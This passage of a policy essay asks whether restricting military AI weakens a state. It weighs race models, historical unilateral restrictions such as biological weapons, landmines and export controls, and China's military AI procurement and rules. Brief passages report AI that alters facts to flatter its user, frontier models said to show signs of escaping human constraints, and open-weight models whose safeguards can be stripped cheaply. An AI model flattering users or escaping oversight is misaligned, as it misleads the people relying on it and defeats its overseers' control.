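A state gives up less capability by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's scenario, the leader can avoid being overtaken by devoting just under 1% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, though its lead still shrinks. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from copying, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates. Timing also matters, because some domestic rules slow the leader late in development, when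 the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too. Those rules make the leader safer but raise the danger for the world.

These models mostly concern artificial general intelligence or something beyond it, where one mistake could harm everyone. A faulty guidance module harms the people near it, and often the army that uses it. The shared danger that discourages racing is therefore weaker for ordinary military AI, but an army has a more selfish reason to be careful, whatever its rival does.

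### From lost sales to lost capability

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more capable firms earn more. The political argument also depends on the reverse effect, that a firm's lost sales weaken its country's armed forces. This is most likely when the armed forces rely on that firm and nobody replaces its lost revenue.

Revenue pays for research, but a small loss of revenue may do little damage. Suppose a law costs a developer 10% of its sales and the developer cuts its research computing by 10%. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling this computing only doubles the pace of research, the cut would slow research by about 5%, or less than three weeks in a year. A firm with large fixed commitments is more vulnerable to lost sales. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. A company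 can't easily shrink such commitments when sales fall short, so it might have to cut research or give up a product. A government could replace the lost revenue with contracts, which would be easier for the Pentagon than for the Danish defence ministry.

Sales volume also affects price. If a drone guidance module costs $5 million to develop and $50 to make, a firm that sells 100,000 must charge $100 each to break even. If it sells only 10,000, it must charge $550, and an army with a fixed budget can buy less than a fifth as many. But if the army already buys most of the modules, losing civilian customers barely changes the price.

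Customers also generate operational data. A firm with thousands of drones in use learns how its software performs with fog, cheap cameras and careless pilots. This data helps an army only if it comes from conditions similar to those the army will face. Drones surveying wheat fields don't encounter jamming or decoys, so a firm with few sales but access to Ukrainian combat footage could easily have the better targeting software.

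Skilled people are slower to replace than money. If a restriction leads a firm to close its drone division and the engineers go abroad, a later government can't bring the team back just by repealing the law. If the engineers move to a domestic defence company instead, the army may even gain.

Restricting alone may weaken a state's military capability for longest when its allies buy from a rival instead. Suppose a law delays a country's air-defence software, and an ally buys a rival's product, trains its crews on it and connects its radars to it. The two armies may then struggle to share targets for years, and the rival can threaten to withhold updates, as Washington withheld Anthropic's newest models from foreigners in June 2026. Losing a few government contracts could therefore harm capability more than losing a million chatbot subscriptions.

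Sales can also shrink a country's lead. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's finding that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained their own models on answers from Anthropic's, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that offered less access abroad would earn less but might also reveal less to foreign competitors.

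### Is it a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line, because a state could "win" permanently only by conquering its rival, disabling its research or threatening it into submission. They also worry that talk of a race creates one, because each side takes the other's spending as proof of hostility.

Probably no single invention will end the competition, but a war can end quickly, so a six-month gap in capability matters a great deal if war breaks out during it. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance that one breaks out during the gap is about 1%, assuming the gap itself doesn't encourage an attack. A government might reasonably accept that risk to avoid a worse one, or refuse it because the loss would be irreversible.

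Another objection is that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by being first with them. Paul Scharre makes a similar point about armed forces, which have often had the same technology as their enemies but used it better or worse. Jervis quotes an example from 1940, when German tanks broke through the Ardennes. France had tanks too, and a properly concentrated reserve of them could have turned the breakthrough into a German disaster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't separate invention from adoption, and that China may be concentrating on adoption while America concentrates on frontier models.

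If this is right, a law that delays the newest model weakens an army less than the idea of an AI race implies, but a restriction on use weakens it more. A rule that keeps soldiers from training with autonomous drones would directly slow adoption, and an army can't copy a rival's experience as easily as its methods.

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that competitors can copy AI models. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that going faster often helps the competitor catch up. This suggests that a state could copy better models quickly once it repealed its own restriction, though building drones and training crews would take longer.

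Some people think AI could soon make even short leads decisive by doing AI research itself. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them, so a rival six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, that chips, factories and electricity would probably limit it, and that the follower's own AI would soon start improving itself too. The disagreement is largely about how tight those physical limits are, and it matters far more for some laws than for others. A pause on frontier models could leave a state very far behind if leads compound, while a rule that an officer must approve each drone strike would have about the same effect whether or not they do.

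## What happened to states that restricted a military technology alone?

In the models, a state that restricts alone usually does badly unless it has a large lead, a strong deterrent or a rival willing to follow. Real examples are scarce. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that states mostly kept to the rules when their enemies did. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote his conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare". They also mention an exception: Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War without any agreement. This is a weak test of restricting alone, because an army can easily do without such a bayonet.

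Five larger cases are more useful. In two, states gave up a type of weapon. In the other three, the United States kept using a technology and restricted only its export, so those cases are mainly evidence about market share.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defences such as immunisation. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In April 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two governments had removed on-site verification from Britain's draft, so neither could inspect the other's laboratories.

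The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites an estimate by Kenneth Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, that it had about 70,000 staff. Moscow denied the programme until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted it under American pressure.

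Premise 3, that rivals won't match a restriction, was true here even after the Soviet Union had signed a treaty. It doesn't follow that American restraint encouraged the Soviet programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion largely to fear of American science and to Soviet biologists who used military money to bring genetic engineering into the country. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's decision. The KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, and a Soviet delegation that visited the former American laboratories in August 1972 complained that the tour was superficial.

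The United States had used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that it still had a secret offensive biological weapons programme, a deception that ended in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that the false reports affected the Soviet decision to continue its own programme. Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a nuclear power. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons may have strengthened their case, but they lost the argument.

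After giving up biological weapons, the United States could no longer answer a biological attack in kind, but it could still answer with nuclear weapons. The Soviet delivery systems were bombs and spray tanks for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were in Europe and China. America's allies therefore bore more of the risk than America did, and they depended on its nuclear threat to deter an attack.

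American ignorance of the Soviet biological weapons program was probably a bigger military problem than the missing stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a judgement that American intelligence about Soviet activities in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Doctors can't prepare a vaccine or antibiotic against an engineered strain they don't know about, and the United States would not have learned which strains the Soviet Union had by keeping its own stockpile.

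The American decision to stop may even have slowed the Soviet programme slightly. According to Leitenberg, virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in earlier American work, and the Soviet Union apparently copied technical details of American bomblets from reports the Pentagon carelessly published. If the Americans had continued, they would probably have given Soviet scientists more to copy. Gan's model of AI competition relies on the same mechanism.

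No American company lost sales when the United States gave up biological weapons, since there was no lawful market for them. The restriction has lasted 57 years, even though The Washington Times (2025) reported an official American finding that Russia still has an offensive programme. The United States has responded with accusations and sanctions but has not resumed making the weapons, which is decent evidence that its government doesn't think it lost much by giving them up.

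### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines are cheap and useful to a defender. They slow soldiers on foot and make it dangerous for engineers to clear a path for tanks. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Poland and Finland joined, along with more than 150 other states, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Poland and Finland had therefore accepted a restriction that did not bind Russia.

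The Ottawa Treaty had large effects among its members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a count of 94 countries that have destroyed stockpiles totaling more than 55 million mines. Even the United States, which is not a member, mostly held back. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States produced no new mines, used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred banned types only to Ukraine, in 2024.

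Russia did not restrict its use of landmines, and Landmine Monitor (2025) lists it with Myanmar as an extensive user. Worldwide, mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) says that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus have "significantly increased" and that the four countries' forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice". The ministers also wanted to signal that they would use every necessary measure to defend their territory. The statement doesn't estimate how many mines they needed or how much difference the mines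 would make, so it is better evidence of how the governments saw the threat than of how much capability they had lost.

Finland did not sign that statement but announced its own withdrawal two weeks later, along with a large rise in defence spending. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Each had to give six months' notice, and according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), a withdrawal would not take effect on schedule if the country entered an armed conflict during that period. A government that feared an invasion therefore had a good reason to leave early.

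Ukraine had not left the mine ban treaty before Russia invaded, and it couldn't withdraw during the war. In July 2025 it tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, but the other members ruled in December that the treaty doesn't allow this. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has given it an "asymmetric advantage". The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured how much ground Ukraine would have held with more mines of its own. But the complaint is plausible, since Russia used mines on a huge scale and evidently thought they helped.

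No enemy attacked the five departing states while they were members, so the only capability they lost was some readiness for war. Finland's case roughly shows how long that readiness takes to regain. Finland announced its withdrawal in April 2025 and began preparing to buy mines when the exit took effect in January 2026. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* (2026) reports that Finland hopes to start domestic production by 2028. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) adds that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make the mines, but that in October the army was still finding out which were interested.

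These mines cost €100 each and are among the simplest weapons an army can buy, yet at least two years and nine months will pass between the decision and the first Finnish-made mine. Imports could shorten the gap. The delay matters for premise 4 because it shows that a state may need years to recover even a weapon that requires no new technology. The price also suggests that lost sales were never important, since a Finnish factory that made a million mines over ten years would have had sales of about €10 million a year.

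In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. Its parliament had voted to withdraw in July 2024. Lithuania cited the threat from Russia, which had used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Poland, Finland and the United States had never joined the convention, so if Lithuania had fought alongside them, it would have been the only one that could not legally fire these weapons.

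The mine ban still has 162 members despite the withdrawals, but the withdrawals may have made restraint harder for other states. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan new mine production, and that in December 2025 Hegseth rescinded the Biden administration's limits on American use.

### Armed drones

The United States has flown armed Predator and Reaper drones since the early 2000s but for years sold them to very few buyers. The main reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement from 1987 that members apply through their own export laws. Members agreed to a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The rule was meant for missiles, but it also covers the Reaper.

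China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of missiles and large drones. When Washington refused or delayed requests for armed drones from countries such as Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Chinese companies sold them the CH-4 or Wing Loong, which look much like the American models. According to arms-transfer data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to early 2023, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

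Turkey's case is odder because Turkey belongs to the regime. It had wanted armed American drones, and opposition in Congress gave it a strong reason to build its own. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial doesn't apply. Turkey has made about two-thirds of armed-drone sales since 2018, China about a quarter and the United States less than a tenth, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Baykar, which makes the TB2, reported exports of about $1.8 billion in 2023.

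American firms could not have won all of this business. A TB2 costs about $5 million and a Reaper roughly six times as much, so many of Turkey's customers would never have bought the American aircraft. The Chinese alternatives also had problems. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, and an American inspector general reported that year that Iraq had more than ten CH-4s but only one was fully fit to fly. Buyers who were refused a Reaper still got drones elsewhere, though not equally good ones.

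The export rule did not directly reduce American capability, since American forces kept all their Reapers and could buy more. It may have weakened their coalitions, because a partner with Chinese drones has Chinese technicians on its air bases and may find it hard to share video with American headquarters. It also did not stop armed drones from spreading. The United States began treating large, slow drones less strictly in 2020, and in 2025 it decided to review their export much as it does for crewed aircraft. Foreign buyers still wanted the American drones, and in 2024 India agreed to buy 31 of a newer version of the Reaper for about $3.5 billion.

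### Commercial satellites

American companies used to launch some of their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two launches failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the American firms Hughes and Loral helped investigate. Congress feared their advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so it passed a law that moved commercial satellites onto the list of munitions from March 1999. Exporting a satellite, or many types of satellite parts, then required a weapons licence from the State Department, even if the customer was British or Canadian.

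European manufacturers took advantage of the American rules. The company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites that it said contained no parts covered by them, and China launched several of these satellites. According to the American satellite industry, the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later estimated that the rules had cost American manufacturers $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009.

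People still disagree about how much of the fall the law caused. Two satellite-telephone companies, Iridium and ICO, filed for bankruptcy five months after the law took effect, and the whole market slumped soon afterwards. European firms were also merging and improving. The market was small, too. If the world orders 20 large communications satellites in a year, losing four orders reduces a country's share by 20 percentage points. In its estimate, the trade group attributed the losses to the rules, but its members wanted the rules changed. Still, buyers who specifically asked for satellites without American parts were presumably reacting to the law, so it must have had some effect.

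There is little sign that lost sales left American forces short of satellites. They could still buy any satellite they wanted, and they remained well ahead of everyone else in space throughout the period. The military worry was that lost sales could hurt small firms that made parts for both civilian and military satellites, such as batteries and radiation-resistant chips. If foreign customers designed their satellites without these firms' parts, the Pentagon might have had to pay more or find a new supplier.

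In January 2013 Congress gave the president power to loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites came off the munitions list in November 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. Later figures for the American share are nearly useless for settling the dispute, because SpaceX soon began building thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network.

### Encryption

Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, but the government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, which would be hard if everyone abroad had strong encryption.

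The encryption that American companies could easily sell abroad was too weak for a bank in Frankfurt to trust safely. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would have taken up to about 26 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for the task for less than $250,000 and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

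The mathematics behind encryption was public, so American export controls did not stop other countries from developing it. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. Most of the lost sales were of ordinary software, such as browsers and databases, in which encryption was one feature among many.

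The government relaxed the rules in several steps, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export strong encryption in retail products after a technical review. Foreign competition was one reason. Online commerce also needed secure connections, the software industry had lobbied hard, and a federal appeals panel had ruled in May 1999 that the published code of an encryption program was protected speech. It's hard to say which of these mattered most, since they all favored looser rules.

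In this case the military argument supported the restriction, because weak foreign encryption helped American intelligence, but the restriction hurt the companies' sales. So a rule can reduce a country's market share while adding to its military capability, at least until foreigners find an alternative. The restriction also weakened security at home, because some companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product and sold the weak one there as well. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some of the American government's, still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could exploit this to break into supposedly secure connections.

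### Why some restrictions lasted

| Case | What the state gave up | Available substitute | Who stayed outside or cheated | What became of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful use to a nuclear power | Nuclear deterrent | Soviet Union, in secret | Still in force after 57 years |
| Mines, for the five states that left | A cheap defensive weapon | Partial, such as artillery and drones | Russia, the likely enemy | Abandoned after 13 to 22 years |
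| Cluster munitions, for Lithuania | A weapon against spread-out targets | Partial, such as other shells and rockets | Russia and most of Lithuania's allies | Abandoned after about 14 years |
| Armed-drone exports | Sales and influence over buyers | Chinese and Turkish drones, for buyers | China, with Turkey selling below the threshold | Loosened in 2020 and 2025 |
| Satellite exports | Sales, and possibly some suppliers | European satellites, for buyers | European manufacturers | Mostly lifted in 2014, except for China |
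| Encryption exports | Sales | Foreign products, for buyers | Software makers in at least 35 countries | Mostly lifted in 2000 |

Military value explains a good deal, and Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best on weapons that aren't especially valuable. But a weapon's value depends on where a country is and whom it expects to fight. Mines changed little between 2012, when Finland joined the treaty, and 2025, but Finland's estimate of how likely it was to need them had changed. Finland has a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, while the United States has an ocean on either side.

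A nearby threat doesn't always lead a state to withdraw, though. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the Ottawa treaty. Mines may be worth less to Norway because its border is much shorter and lies in the far north. But Norway also helped create the treaty and values it for other reasons. A government's attachment to a rule can apparently outweigh some loss of capability.

Which states join a restriction matters more than how many do. The more than 150 other members of the landmine ban did nothing for Finland's security as long as Russia stayed outside. For an export rule, the state that most needs to join is one that can sell buyers a substitute, and it may well be an ally. European companies did more than Chinese ones to undermine the US satellite rule, though Europe posed no military threat to the United States.

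Opponents of all three export rules could point to lost orders, so it is risky to treat the repeal of those rules as evidence that they had harmed national security. Satellite manufacturers could have won repeal even if the rule's military benefit had been larger than their lost sales. By contrast, nobody had a commercial reason to campaign against Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, because no American firm planned to sell them. Six restrictions are far too few to separate these influences statistically, especially as the threat from Russia and the value of mines increased at the same time.

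### How far AI resembles these cases

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, such as the one in the Senate draft, is closest to Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. If Russia secretly let a computer decide to launch, the world would be more dangerous, but American submarines could still retaliate. A general ban on military AI would be very different, because the armed forces hardly needed biological weapons but now use AI for tasks ranging from contracts to target lists.

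Autonomous weapons have more in common with mines, which also go off without anyone deciding to attack a particular person. They are often cheap, and they appeal most to a country that has too few soldiers and a dangerous neighbour. A ban that Russia ignored would therefore probably come under the same pressure in Finland and Poland. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies rely on it. It is too late to do that for terminal guidance in Ukraine. An early ban may still be possible for weapons that hunt people without a human choosing the target, because few if any armies depend on them yet.

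Recovery could be faster or slower than Finland's. A government could legalise an autonomous mode and send the software to existing drones within days, if someone had already written and tested it. Otherwise, the army would need realistic test data and trained crews, which could take longer to obtain than a simple mine.

Limits on selling frontier models abroad resemble the encryption rules in that both restrict software, which is easy to copy once someone has it. But a competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. Fewer countries can therefore offer a substitute, so a restriction on models might last longer. Current American controls on AI chips might also last longer, because chips are even harder to copy. However, a buyer doesn't need the best product. The countries that bought Chinese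 drones settled for worse ones, and a ministry that couldn't get an American model might settle for a Chinese one that was six months behind.

These cases differ greatly from a national pause on frontier AI because each concerned a particular kind of product, and most of the rules didn't restrict the underlying science. American biologists went on studying dangerous microbes after 1969, and American firms went on improving satellites and encryption for customers at home. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A pause would be narrower than such a ban, but it would stop the development of models that civilians and soldiers both use. If it lasted long enough to matter, the country could fall behind in the technology itself, which didn't happen to the United States in any of these cases.

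## How fast is China's military adopting AI, and what rules bind it?

Finland left the mine ban because of Russia, which had never joined it. In arguments about AI, the rival is usually China. Under Premise 3, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would keep adopting military AI even if the United States restricted its own. Outsiders can see little of the AI the PLA has in service, so most of the evidence concerns what it has tried to buy.

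### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, apparently to attract firms that have never worked for it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. In many, the PLA sought ways to find American ships and submarines. In others, it sought decision-support systems for targeting, software to predict political unrest from news and social media, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

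The requests don't show that the PLA has working systems, and the three researchers, all at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), say they can't tell which projects succeeded. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The collection includes no major weapons and nothing classified, so it may miss the most important programmes. It also counts virtual-reality equipment and data collection as AI-related, so the total overstates the PLA's activity in AI in the narrow sense.

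Contracts are better evidence, because the PLA has at least chosen someone to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Only 338 of those organisations, about 22%, won more than one. State-owned arms companies such as CETC and NORINCO won the most, but Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* notes that firms outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts. The PLA is evidently trying out many suppliers, but it is unknown how much of their software its soldiers use.

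### DeepSeek on a military network

The PLA's interest in generative AI centres on Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so an army can use it without an internet connection or a contract with the developer. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. That is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

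The PLA has requested AI for a wide range of work. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit's August 2025 request for DeepSeek to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths, and another request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, also reports requests for a training range for cyber attacks and a tool for writing medical records. In May 2026 the PLA asked for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run on an internal network to help write software and build AI agents. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

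Unlike the Pentagon, the PLA doesn't publish user numbers for its generative AI, so claims that either military is adopting language models faster are mostly guesses.

### Parades, patents and doubts

China's September 2025 parade featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, but not whether its software can distinguish military from civilian vehicles. Patents are also limited evidence, since the military may never use a patented method. A Reuters review of patents and tenders, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), did find PLA affiliates both seeking and using AI chips from Huawei, though Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979,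 so its AI has no combat record like that of Ukraine's drones or Maven.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous control, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The head of a PLA engineering university argued in the journal *China Military Science* for using AI to automate decisions in real time.

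Other Chinese officers and researchers are more cautious. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found one DeepSeek model too large for small drones and complained that another sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described AI that alters facts to suit its user's biases as a "severe threat".

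The Communist Party's tight control of the army may hold back autonomy more than any of these technical faults. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily* think drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and that American analysts doubt the Party will let officers decide for themselves. Software that finds a target in seconds helps little if a captain must wait 20 minutes for permission to attack it. But the Party's distrust of its officers could also encourage the use of AI. Probasco and colleagues think it is one reason the PLA wants decision-support systems, which could make up for officers whose judgement it doubts.

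### Strict rules for civilians

Chinese law restricts civilian generative AI quite heavily. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must train it on lawfully obtained data and keep its answers in line with "core socialist values". If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also submit to a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered with the national internet regulator. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

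ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes upcoming rules meant to leave decisions with the users of AI agents. China still has no single national AI law, but its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

China is also preparing to restrict its own AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of 16 October lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese firm would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Like the old American rules on encryption, these controls could cost Chinese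 firms sales without depriving the PLA of anything.

China checks chatbots before release more strictly than the United States does, and its army still buys AI from more than 1,500 organisations. So the broadest version of the argument against regulation, that any binding rule on AI weakens a country militarily, looks wrong.

China provides much weaker evidence about restrictions on military use, because it hasn't tried any that outsiders can examine. The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a PLA unit running a copy of Qwen on its own network. Many of the rules also concern political speech, and training a chatbot to avoid certain subjects has little effect on software that looks for submarines. Nobody knows how good Chinese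 models would be without the rules, but they might be better, and so might the military's copies.

Official Chinese writers worry about this too. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, criticises the European Union for rules so strict they hold back innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

### The autonomous weapons China would ban

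China told UN talks in Geneva in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a working paper of 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
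3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Few weapons that an army would want fit this description. A drone that hunts for armoured vehicles and attacks them by itself has the first two features, but it lacks the third if its operator can recall it, the fourth if it doesn't attack civilian vehicles, and the fifth if its software stays the same during the flight. China could therefore deploy thousands of them while supporting a ban. The 2022 paper allows weapons with a high degree of autonomy as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, the last condition is hard to meet, because jamming can block the order to stop. But the position paper isn't binding, and China appears to have published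 no binding rule that holds the PLA to this condition.

In November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay under the name Qing Yuan that expressed much more alarm about AI in general. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might threaten human survival. It also argues that armed forces are deploying autonomous platforms faster and that command systems are shortening the time for decisions, so a mistake by an algorithm could quickly escalate a conflict.

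jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It appeared four days before Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. A companion piece, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends beginning cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and holding a "long-term dialogue" on autonomous weapons. That is some evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, but it gives little reason to expect them to match an American restriction on weapons soon.

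Premise 3 is easier to defend for Russia. Russia voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and says the existing law of war is enough. It is also at war and already uses the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, so it would lose something now under a ban. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the V2U's computer is a Chinese product built around a small Nvidia module, of a kind sold for robots and cameras. Russia has no frontier model, but the V2U suggests it doesn't need one to make an autonomous drone. A restriction on frontier models would not affect most of this threat, whether or not Russia joined it.

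### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates usually put Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came fourth of 189 models in an independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had more capable models than Opus 4.8 by then, so the ranking shows that the gap is small but not that it has closed.

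In cyber operations the gap may be smaller still. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, concludes that nobody can still assume a safe six-month American lead there. Its main example is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer found that this model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. Access has changed more, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. On one cyber test cited by Zhou, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, but one test is weak evidence of how a model would perform against a defended military network.

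The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying from American models. If they are right, an American pause would also slow China, as in Gan's model.

### How much do chips explain?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Trump administration partly loosened these restrictions in December 2025 by creating a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to buyers who certify that they won't use it for military purposes, according to the House Select Committee on China report *Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*.

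Buyers have also found ways around the controls. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in six and a half months. That is far fewer than the many thousands a developer uses to train a frontier model, but it includes only purchases the group could find in public contracts. A September 2026 study listed among CSET's *Reports* describes chip smuggling as large-scale.

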